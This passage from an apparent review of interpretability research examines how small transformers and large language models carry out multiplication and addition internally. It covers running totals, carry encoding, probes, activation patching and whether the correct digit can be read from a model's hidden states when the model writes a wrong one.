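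The model whose training began with written steps got every test product right. The directly trained model got less than 1% right, and a larger, 12-layer version did no better. Neither model writes steps when tested, so the successful one must do the intermediate work in its activations.

It does this by storing digit pairs at earlier tokens and collecting them later. In the first layer, each attention head looks at just two digits, one from each operand. In the second layer, heads at the token where the model is about to write a digit look back at the tokens that hold the relevant pairs. For the hundreds digit, the model needs the three pairs in that column and the carry from the columns to its right. It finds most of them in three places:

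| Token where the model stores the pair | Digits it combines there |
|---|---|
| Units digit of the second operand | a₂ with b₀ |
| Hundreds digit of the second operand | a₁ with b₁, and a₀ with b₂ |
| Units digit of the answer | a₁ with b₀, and a₀ with b₁ |

Bai and colleagues describe the stored items as partial products, but strictly, an attention head outputs a weighted mix of the codes for two digits. The mixes form ten clusters, one for each value of one digit. Within each cluster, the ten values of the other digit are arranged in the same pattern as the clusters, on a smaller scale. The mix identifies the pair of digits, but a later step, perhaps in the MLP, still has to turn 3 and 7 into 21. Bai and colleagues do not trace that step.

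The successful model also represents digits with Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10. When its final activations are plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one. A fit with six terms (a constant and waves of those periods) explains 99% of the variation in those activations. Six terms would explain over half of the variation in ten random values, so the 99% is less striking than it sounds, but the directly trained model shows no obvious pattern.

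For the most important comparison, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the running total, tₖ, from the last layer, after attention and before the MLP, for five of the middle and later digits. The probe's average error was much smaller in the successful model. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes this as a yes-or-no difference, saying that researchers could decode the running sums in the successful model but not in the other.

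A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, but two other results support the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured how the logits for each answer digit responded. In the directly trained model, the logits for the middle digits did not respond properly to earlier operand digits that those answer digits depend on. The model was therefore not using a correct running total to write the middle digits, even if its activations contained one.

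They then repeated the direct training, but also trained two attention heads in the second layer to produce an output from which a linear readout could recover the running total tₖ. With this extra objective and no written steps, the same two-layer design got 99% of products right. The network therefore had enough capacity, but ordinary training had not led it to form the total. The study did not patch the running total from one problem into another, so this is evidence about what the model needed to learn but doesn't show what it used on any particular product.

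The failing model quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but never mastered the four digits in between. About 81% of its digits were correct, so a typical wrong product had six or seven correct digits out of eight.

### A carry on a ring

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from writing numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where every further step involves only neighbouring cells. Because the grid already contains the digit products, only the adding and carrying remain. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of up to six binary digits, and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. Transformers given the same grid learned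 the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. Wei also cites a training method by Qiu and colleagues that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%, so failure is not inevitable even when the digits are written in a line.

A much smaller change in layout, adding spaces between digits, can also greatly improve accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers up to 9,999, with answers written from left to right and no intermediate steps. The three models trained with spaces between digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. The only model they trained without spaces got 1% right.

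When digits are adjacent, the activation at one digit has to represent that digit and also prepare the next. A space has no digit to represent, so the activation there can be used for the carry. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but they have not ruled out others, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow.

At the space before each answer digit, the model encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. After the fourth layer, the activations for the thousands digit lie around the ring in order of the carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. After the sixth and last layer, they cluster by the digit the model is about to write.

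Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses this code. Suppose the column sum for the thousands is 143 and the incoming carry is 10. The running total is 153, so the digit is 3. If the researchers copy in the activation from another problem with the same column sum but a carry of 5, the total should become 148 and the digit should change to 8. Patching the space before the thousands digit changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other single token at those layers had almost no effect. In another test with several carries, the thousands digit shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

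The result is less clear for some other columns. For the ten-thousands digit, the carry first has an effect at the neighbouring space, before the hundred-thousands digit, and even there patching succeeds in under 40% of cases. The test also cannot distinguish the carry from the running total, because the paired problems have the same column sum. In either case, patching gives causal evidence, which the probe for the running total does not, that the model uses an intermediate quantity that appears nowhere in its output.

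The remaining errors are mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and they are almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would produce such an error, as in 908 for 34 × 27. The same error would occur if the model formed the correct total but slightly misread the digit's position on a circle. So a model that has learned to form the totals can still get a product wrong, and we can't tell from the size of the error whether the total was correct.

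### What is known about large models

Researchers know much less about how large pretrained models multiply, though these models can certainly do more than the small ones that fail. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models on products of two four-digit numbers with no written working, and accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Written working makes a large difference on harder problems. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with its maximum amount of reasoning and 14.2% with the minimum. A model that writes out a total can read it back from the text instead of having to keep it in its activations. In June 2026, sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* recorded perfect scores for three models on products of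 up to nine digits by nine, but the models may have reasoned before answering, so these scores do not show what they can do in a single pass.

Large models do seem to fail in the calculation. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same problems in text, images and audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they often got the product wrong. Accuracy fell as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits increased. This measure is 16 for 34 × 27 and 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros, and accuracy was often close to zero above 100. One would expect this pattern if each additional digit product or carry were another chance to fail, but it does not show which quantity a model lacked on a given problem.

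Some suggestive evidence comes from older models. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) ran Llama 2 and Mistral 7B many times on each problem with random parts of the network switched off, and recorded the probability given to the correct digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. With the school method, the last digit should be easier, because it depends only on the last digits of the operands, while the first digit can depend on the whole calculation (31 × 31 is 961, but 32 × 32 is 1,024).

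Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models round. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400, for example, gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064, and requires none of the exact totals. The errors therefore differ from GPT-J's in addition, where the last digit is usually right and the size is wrong. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits correctly, the average for the last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43, although the last digit doesn't depend on them. So a wrong last digit in a long product doesn't prove that the model can't multiply the two final digits.

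Transformers may recall small products from memory. There are only 100 products of two one-digit numbers, compared with 81 million of two four-digit numbers. In the training data for *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), about 8,000 of 300,000 examples were one-digit products, so each appeared roughly 80 times. A small GPT-2 trained on data of this kind did well on products of one- and two-digit numbers and very poorly on larger ones. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on one-digit products for both models it tested, but only 50% on two-digit products for the Qwen model. These results are consistent with memorisation but do not establish it, because a model that reliably calculated small products would score just as well. A model could also remember products in pieces, through neurons like the memorised heuristics that Nikankin and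 colleagues describe, rather than as a table of whole answers.

Written working allows a more direct test. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three models multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and then their sum. For 34 × 27, the partial products are 238 and 680. The researchers changed one of them in the text, say from 238 to 241, and checked whether the model wrote 921, the sum of the altered working. If it still writes 918, it must have got the correct product from somewhere other than the altered line.

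Hong and colleagues trained a probe on the outcomes and used it to estimate how often the written partial products determine the sum. The estimates were 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, 60% for Gemma 2 9B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. They attribute the other cases to direct recall, but the test doesn't justify this, because that group contains every sum that fails to match the altered numbers, including mistakes in adding. A model that ignored the altered line could also have recalculated the product from the operands.

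A model that can identify partial products does not necessarily use them to multiply. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found that training on multiplication made models better at identifying the partial products of several methods at once, whereas a model that followed one method would probably need only that method's partial products. Teaching models the partial products first did not help them learn to multiply.

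### What a wrong product contains

Suppose a model states 838 for 34 × 27 because it left out the partial product 4 × 2. Only the last digit is correct, though the model's activations may well contain both operands. Its tens total was 23, and the correct total, 31, never existed anywhere in the network. The model therefore never held the correct answer, 918.

The directly trained model in the study by Bai and colleagues is the best-documented case of this kind. It gets six or seven digits out of eight right, which puts it at the second of the five grades, with parts of the result but not the whole. The missing running totals explain its errors better than the idea that it held the full product and garbled it. When a product is long for the model in question, the answer is often wrong because the model never formed a total it needed. The evidence for this is strong in small transformers trained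 only to multiply. It is mostly indirect in large pretrained ones, where the fall in accuracy with length and the correct first digits both fit this explanation.

As in digit-by-digit addition, a model can produce a correct product without representing the whole number internally. A researcher looking for a true value behind a wrong eight-digit answer should therefore look for the running total at the first wrong digit.

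## Reading the correct digit from a model that answers wrongly

When a model writes its answer one digit at a time, a researcher can look for the correct digit at the point where the model goes wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) does this for the leading digit of three-digit sums. Its probes found the correct digit more than 90% of the time on a set of sums that the model got wrong about half the time. This result bears more directly on slips than most of the circuit studies do, because those examined correct answers. But a probe can find the correct digit even if the model never worked it out.

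### The experiment

The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and gives every digit its own token. It was asked to add two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%. All but one of these mistakes included a wrong hundreds digit, so a probe for that digit covers nearly every mistake. About two-thirds also had a wrong tens digit, and 16% had a wrong last digit.

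Because slips are rare, Sun and colleagues built a set of 800 queries, balanced between right and wrong answers and across the stated leading digits 2 to 9. For each query they recorded the activation h at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit. They trained separate probes at every layer on 560 of the queries and tested them on the other 240.

They compared four kinds of probe. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and rounds it to a whole number. The logistic probe computes ten weighted sums, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest. The MLP probe is a small neural network with 512 hidden units. The circular probe projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

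θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

digit = 10θ / 2π

Here w₁ and w₂ are learned lists of weights, and atan2 gives the angle of the point whose coordinates are the two weighted sums. Each digit takes up 36°, as on Levy and Geva's digit circles.

The circular, logistic and MLP probes predicted the digit that Gemma was about to state more accurately at deeper layers, and their accuracy levelled off at around 92% in the last four or five. Their accuracy on the true digit followed a similar curve and also passed 90%. The linear probe failed on the stated digit at every layer. Results were similar for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), for a mixture of additions and subtractions, and for operands of up to five digits.

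### What 90% implies about the slips

A probe that only read the stated digit would score about 50% on the true digit, because the two differ in half of the queries. The balance also gives a minimum for the probe's accuracy on the wrong answers. Let R be its accuracy where Gemma was right and W its accuracy where Gemma was wrong. The overall accuracy is

A = (R + W) / 2

Half the model's answers in the test set were wrong, so the probe's overall accuracy, A, is the average of its accuracy on right answers, R, and on wrong answers, W. Since R cannot exceed 1, W is at least 2A − 1. With A at 90%, the probe must have found the true digit in at least 80% of the cases where the model was wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, a probe could have reached 90% without finding the true digit in any of those cases.

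With 240 test queries, a measured 90% is uncertain by almost four percentage points either way, which makes the minimum uncertain by almost eight. Even so, information that identifies the correct digit was clearly available in most of the slips.

In Gemma, the probes began to read the true digit and the stated digit at about the same depth. This does not suggest that Gemma had the true digit first and replaced it later. If it had, one would expect the true digit to become readable some layers before the stated one, as in the broken calculator.

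### Detecting and correcting errors

If one probe reads the stated digit and another reads the true digit, a disagreement between them signals a mistake. Sun and colleagues built error detectors this way, and also trained a single MLP to predict directly whether the leading digit would be wrong. Most of the detectors classified more than 90% of queries correctly in the later layers, and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

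The researchers then tested school word problems that require only addition, with new three-digit numbers inserted. Gemma wrote out its working as a series of equations, and they read the activation at the equals sign of one equation per solution, 685 in all. Detectors trained only on bare sums were right about 85% of the time, but each equation was almost a bare sum. When Gemma wrote its working in ordinary prose, the best probe for the true digit scored 69%, while the best probe for the stated digit scored 87%. If half the answers in that test set were also wrong, a score of 69% shows only that the probe found the true digit in at least 38% of the wrong answers.

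Sun and colleagues also used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they inserted a remark that the step looked suspicious, followed by the same equation up to the equals sign, and had Gemma complete it again. This corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Stronger wording in the remark corrected fewer of the wrong steps.

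Gemma got a second attempt but not the decoded digit, so its low success rate doesn't show that the true digit was missing the first time. The successes don't show that the digit was present then either, since the model may have computed it only on the second attempt.

### Does the probe do the sum itself?

To check whether the probes were adding the operands themselves, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the operands' digits. Accuracy ranged from 88% for the first operand's tens digit to 100% for the second operand's last digit. If the errors were independent, the hundreds and tens digits of both operands would all be right in about 82% of the queries, which should be enough to work out most of the sums' leading digits. Yet the probes predicted the true leading digit accurately only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes were not simply doing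 the arithmetic.

This is reasonable evidence, but it compares different layers. A network may hold the operands at layer 5 in a form that is hard to add from, then rearrange them by layer 20 into one that makes addition easy. A probe with only 560 training examples could then fail at layer 5 and succeed at layer 20 even though the model had not computed the sum. The control would be stronger if it measured how well a probe could do from the operands alone at the same deep layer.

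Sun and colleagues favor the interpretation that the probes "refine partial, noisy information about the result" that Gemma's own output step fails to decode fully, rather than recover a clean copy of the right answer. On the five-grade scale, this is closer to the second grade (parts of the result) than to the third (a whole value that anyone can read off).

### Why a leading digit is easy to obtain

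How much a probe's success shows depends on which digit it reads. Suppose that an activation codes the two operands a and b on straight lines, and that the model has not combined them. A weighted sum of the coordinates can then give

s = (a + b)/100 − 0.495

The constant makes s round to the leading digit of the sum. For 436 + 359 = 795, s is 7.455, which rounds to 7. For a sum of 800, s is 7.505, which rounds to 8.

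A logistic probe doesn't round, but it can get the same result by giving each digit k the score

ks − k²/2

This works because the squared distance between s and k is s² − 2ks + k². Since s² is the same for every digit, the digit closest to s has the highest score. In the example, 6 scores 26.73, 7 scores 27.69 and 8 scores 27.64. The probe correctly outputs 7, and all of the addition happened in the probe.

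The lines need not be accurate either. An estimate of the total that is off by e gives the wrong leading digit only if the true total lies within e of a multiple of 100, on the relevant side. If totals are evenly spread, the chance of this is e/100. An estimate that is off by 8 on average therefore still gives the right leading digit 92% of the time. (A set in which half of the queries are slips may not be evenly spread. If Gemma tends to slip on totals close to a multiple of 100, a rough estimate would do worse on exactly those queries.)

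Two results count against this explanation for Gemma. If a logistic probe could have used an accurate line for the total, the linear probe should also have done well, because rounding s leads to the same choice. Sun and colleagues found that linear probes performed poorly. The circular probe's success doesn't fit either. If both its coordinates depend on s alone, the point they define moves along a straight line as s grows, so its angle from the centre must change by less than 180°, but the digits from 2 to 9 span 252°. The successful probes were therefore probably not reading a line alone. They could still have combined more complicated codes for the operands, or a rough size estimate with something else.

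### Why a last digit is harder

The last digit of a sum is different. Suppose the activation has a period-10 circle for each operand, with angles x and y, and the model has not combined them. The last digit of the sum lies at the angle x + y, so a probe needs cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). But a linear regression can only output a function of x plus a function of y, p(x) + q(y).

The argument behind Haiku's lookup features also shows that this cannot work. Take last digits of 0 and 5, which lie at opposite points of the circle:

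| Last digits | cos(x + y) |
|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 1 |
| 5 + 5 | 1 |
| 0 + 5 | −1 |
| 5 + 0 | −1 |

For any function of the form p(x) + q(y), the first two values must have the same total as the last two, because both totals contain the same four contributions. Here the totals are 2 and −2, so cos(x + y) can't be written in that form. If the digits are evenly spread and one operand is fixed, cos(x + y) averages zero over the ten possible last digits of the other. Neither operand alone helps predict the value, so even the best regression is useless and predicts zero every time. Computing cos(x + y) as cos x cos y − sin x sin y requires products, and a linear probe can't multiply coordinates.

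A logistic probe does a little better because it only has to give the right digit the highest score, but the same four sums limit it. If it got all four right, the digit 0 would have a higher total score than the digit 5 over the first two sums and a lower one over the last two. This is impossible because each digit's total is made of the same contributions over both pairs of sums, so the probe must get at least one of the four wrong. The 100 pairs of last digits divide into 25 such groups, so a logistic probe that has only separate codes for the two last digits can get at most 75% of the pairs right.

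So if a linear or logistic probe reads the last digit almost perfectly, the operands must already have interacted somewhere in the network. The same success on a leading digit doesn't establish this. An MLP probe is weaker evidence in either case, because its hidden layer can supply the missing products. For any two numbers p and q,

4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)²

and a layer of simple units can approximate a square closely.

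Sun and colleagues tested the hundreds digit, which is less informative than the last digit, because it is the only one Gemma has to produce at the equals sign. Gemma may not have computed the last digit by then. The last digit would be a better test in a model such as Llama 3, which has to produce the whole number at once.

### Control tasks

The standard check on a powerful probe comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo cannot have represented the random labels, so accuracy on them reflects the probe's own ability to recognise words and memorise their labels. They define a probe's selectivity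 as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task. The control task shows that the MLP could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy.

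For sums, a researcher could give each combination of the operands' hundreds digits a fixed random label. Only 36 combinations have a total below 1,000, so each would occur about 15 times among 560 training queries. But random labels mainly test whether a probe can memorise. A linear probe that obtained the leading digit by adding the operands itself could still do badly on random labels, and so appear selective, because the leading digit is an easier function of the operands than a random label is.

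A control task therefore needs to be solvable by the same shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The control task gives each position a random label, shared by all states from that position. For addition, a suitable control would be a quantity such as a + 2b, which is as easy to obtain from linearly coded operands as a + b, but which the model does not need to compute. If a probe reads both equally well, its success with a + b is not evidence that the model added.

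### Copies and mixtures

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) develops a similar idea into a series of tests. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as bare additions, an ordinary probe read both operands from a single activation with 96% to 100% accuracy. A probe for the sum might therefore be reading the operands on such prompts.

The first test measures how accurate a probe could be from the inputs alone. Merin gives the probe plain codes for the operands' digits instead of the model's activations and calls the resulting accuracy the copy ceiling. Only accuracy above this ceiling shows that the model has combined the operands. The 75% limit derived above is a theoretical version of this ceiling for one task.

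Even a result above the ceiling doesn't show that the model added. A network that mixes two numbers arbitrarily can produce a distinct activation for every pair, from which a linear probe can read any function of the pair. Merin probed Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote a sum or difference of two digits. The probes read four random functions of the digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, as high as for the sum and the difference. By the argument about last digits, such a probe shows that the operands have interacted, but not that the model computed their sum in particular.

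Merin therefore compares problems that differ only in the operation. Let D₊ be the share of the activations' remaining variation that a + b explains on addition problems, minus the share that a − b explains on the same problems. Let D₋ be the reverse on subtraction problems. Their average,

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

is high only if the activation favours whichever result the problem asks for. A fixed preference for sums would raise D₊ and lower D₋ by the same amount. The measure detected a computed value in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B just before the models wrote it, and in none of 420 artificial data sets that contained only mixtures.

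A probe can also decode a value that the model does not use. In two-step problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a probe read the result of the first step from the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy. Merin then replaced the entire activation at all five tokens between the first step's equation and the token before the answer. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of the answers changed as they would if those tokens had passed on the first result. Replacing the activation at an operand's own token changed 88% to 90% of them. Sun and colleagues report no comparable intervention on the true digit, so their result does not reach the fifth grade, which requires evidence that the model uses the value.

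### The model's second choice

A simpler way to look for the right answer is to check the model's output probabilities. Suppose that on 436 + 359 Gemma gives the digit 8 a probability of 52% and the digit 7 a probability of 46%. It states 8, which is wrong, but its second choice is the correct digit, so no probe is needed to find it. In that case, finding the 7 inside Gemma would show little more than that 7 was a close second.

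Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe this situation for factual questions with a margin, the logit of the right token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

M = z(right) − z(rival)

If the right token can be decoded from earlier layers but M is negative at the output, the model contains evidence for the right answer but outputs another. One study found that this describes a substantial fraction of factual errors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers ranked it first for most failures in most of the models, although the full answer was usually still wrong.

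When a model gets a factual question wrong, the right answer is often among its leading candidates. Another paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), looked at the most likely first tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In about two-fifths of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, one of these tokens began the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines 128 wrong answers for which a Qwen model had given the right concept at least 20% of the probability. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) finds that, before the reply begins, the right answer usually ranks first or second on questions that a model gets wrong in open form but right as multiple choice. On other errors, its median rank is between four and eight.

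The model's second-choice digit should be an even stronger baseline, since there are only ten digits to choose from. It would be stronger still if the wrong digit only narrowly outscores the correct one. This seems to happen in Qwen3-4B, where Wen and colleagues found that the model confuses neighbouring digits that its output layer can barely separate.

Always taking the second choice can't match the results of Sun and colleagues, because the second choice is wrong whenever the first is right. But the margin may indicate when to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a small margin flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and that the true digit comes second in 90% of the wrong answers. Taking the second choice for flagged queries and the first choice for the rest would then give the right digit in 90% of the correct half and 81% of the wrong half, or about 86% overall.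 That is not far below the probes' accuracy, and it requires only the model's output.

The cleanest version of this baseline trains the same probe on the ten digit logits instead of the whole activation. This comparison is especially important at the last layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the rescaled activation. A logistic probe there can learn something close to the output matrix and then adjust it for the model's typical mistakes. Sun and colleagues compare their error detectors only with guessing the more common class, so their results don't show how well the true digit could be predicted from Gemma's output alone.

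### What hidden states add to the output

Several studies from late 2026 make this kind of comparison for error detection on other tasks. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline from the question, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much a probe on the hidden states improved it. The two tasks were recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues and answering multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with chance at 0.5.

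| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

On the recall task, a probe that scored well on its own added almost nothing to the baseline. On multiple choice it added more, but the gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included Llama's full reply. A detector's score relative to guessing is therefore a poor guide to how much information the hidden states add.

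A probe may also be detecting how difficult the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that had only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions, so hidden states sometimes contain a good deal of information that the question does not reveal.

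*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar problem in a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on a second set of puzzles, confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant, the probe still rated the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

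Difficulty could matter in the same way for sums. Gemma gets only about 1% of three-digit additions wrong, and those sums may have something in common, such as a carry into the hundreds column or a total close to a multiple of 100. A detector could then recognise the type of sum Gemma tends to get wrong, without any evidence that the model held the right digit. A classifier trained only on the operands' digits would show how well the sum alone predicts Gemma's errors. Kirin's method would also apply to sums. If a researcher gives Gemma the same sum in two formats and it answers only one correctly, the operands and the true digit are identical in both prompts, so a detector that tells them apart must be using something else.

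## What is right and what is wrong inside a slip

Sun and colleagues could read the correct digit in most of Gemma's slips, but their probes don't show which step of the addition failed. Wen and colleagues split the calculation into a column sum and a carry and looked for each separately. In most of the slips they studied, they could still read at least one of the two.

### An exact column sum and an approximate carry

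The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and writes one digit per token. It added three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems without writing out its working. Wen and colleagues recorded the activation after the last layer, mainly just before the fifth digit, and stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no slip in this set can be the result of an earlier wrong digit.

To write a digit, the model needs the column sum and the carry from the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2 with three operands. The carry can depend on every column further right. Wen and colleagues express this dependence as a single number, the carry potential:

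Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the column sum one place to the right, r₂ the next one, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1, the digit is 6 and the answer is 651.

On this account, the model has the exact column sum but only an estimate of Φ, which random noise shifts up or down before the model rounds it down to get the carry. In the example, the noise would have to be about half a unit to change the carry. A much smaller error would change it in 147 + 255 = 402, where the hundreds column adds up to 3 and Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. If the model's estimate is 0.99, the carry becomes 0 and the model writes 3 instead of 4.

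Let d be the distance from Φ down to the nearest whole number, and σ the typical size of the noise. The chance of a wrong carry is then

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second those that come out too high. Wen and colleagues fitted a σ of about 0.05. With this noise, an estimate 0.02 above a whole number fails about 34% of the time and one 0.1 above fails about 2% of the time. An estimate at 1.51 practically never fails.

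Qwen3-4B's errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and the fitted curve explains 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even an estimate exactly halfway between two whole numbers fails about 5% of the time.

The formula predicts where errors occur better than it predicts how many there are. With noise of 0.05, it predicts that about 4% of digits will be wrong, averaged over all values of Φ, which would leave roughly two-thirds of these long sums entirely correct. In a test with sums of the same kind, Qwen3-4B got only 28% entirely correct. The noise may vary from digit to digit, or there may be another source of error.

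### Reading the parts separately

Wen and colleagues trained logistic probes on the final activation before the fifth digit.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated digit | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| True digit | 94.85% |
| Whether the stated digit is right | 82.41% |

The result for the column sum is good evidence that the network had combined the digits in that column. If it had only encoded the digits separately, a logistic probe could get at most 75% right, by the same argument as for the last digit of 36+59. The network also seems to hold the correct column sum during most slips. On a set in which half of the stated digits were wrong, an MLP probe read the full column sum, from 0 to 27, with 89.35% accuracy, so it must have been right in at least 78.7% of the slips.

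The 94.85% accuracy for the true digit is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues balanced that test set across the ten digits but do not report balancing it between right and wrong answers. If a tenth of the set were slips, a probe could reach 94.85% while finding the true digit in only about half of the slips.

### How many wrong digits the probes repair

A more direct test is to use a probe's prediction as the digit and count how many mistakes disappear. Wen and colleagues did this across all digit positions, with a model that got 86.26% of digits right on its own.

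| What chooses the digit | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept | Digits right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked again after a probe flags the digit | 0.08% | 99.98% | 79.90% |
| The model, with its activation pushed towards a probe's choice | 30.58% | 96.97% | 88.27% |
| A probe for the true digit | 31.73% | 97.65% | 89.13% |
| Probes for column sum and carry | 44.39% | 94.07% | 87.27% |
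| The same two probes, with a tolerance of 0.1 | 30.46% | 98.13% | 89.56% |
| Column-sum probe plus the true carry | 69.3% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Carry probe plus the true column sum | 65.4% | 94.6% | 90.5% |

With the tolerance, the method replaces the model's digit only if that digit doesn't fit any carry within 0.1 of the estimate. This corrects fewer mistakes but makes fewer correct digits wrong, which matters because correct digits are far more common.

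The probe trained to find the true digit repaired 31.73% of the mistakes. Wen and colleagues take these repairs as confirmation that the model retains the correct information when it states a wrong digit. At the fifth digit, 93% of the errors were off by exactly one, so someone who knew only that a digit was wrong could repair about 47% of the errors there by adding or subtracting one at random. The probes had a harder task, because their input did not mark which digits were wrong, but their repair rate is still a weak basis for a claim about slips in general.

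The figure may be low partly because the true digit was also the stated digit in most of the probe's training examples. The probe could therefore do well by reading the stated digit, without learning to distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues trained their probes on a set in which half of the answers were wrong and found the true digit far more often, though they also used a different model and much shorter sums. A probe trained mainly on slips might recover the true digit more often from Qwen3-4B too.

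The last two rows of the table show how often each probe was right in a slip. When the researchers supply the true carry, the result is correct exactly when the column-sum probe is correct, so that probe was right in 69.3% of the slips. By the same reasoning, the carry probe was right in 65.4%. The two probes together repaired 42.3% of the slips in the same experiment, compared with the roughly 45% (0.693 × 0.654) expected if their errors were independent.

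In most slips at least one part of the result is intact, which meets the second of the five grades. The third grade requires the whole value to be decodable, or the whole digit if the model writes digit by digit. These probes decoded the whole digit in about a third to 44% of the slips. The 69.3% figure doesn't count towards this grade because the researchers took the carry from the question, not the model.

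Wen and colleagues identify the carry as the main bottleneck because supplying it raises overall accuracy much more than supplying the column sum does. But most of that difference comes from correct digits that the carry probe would have made wrong. On the digits that were already wrong, the gap is small (69.3% against 65.4%).

### Where the noise enters

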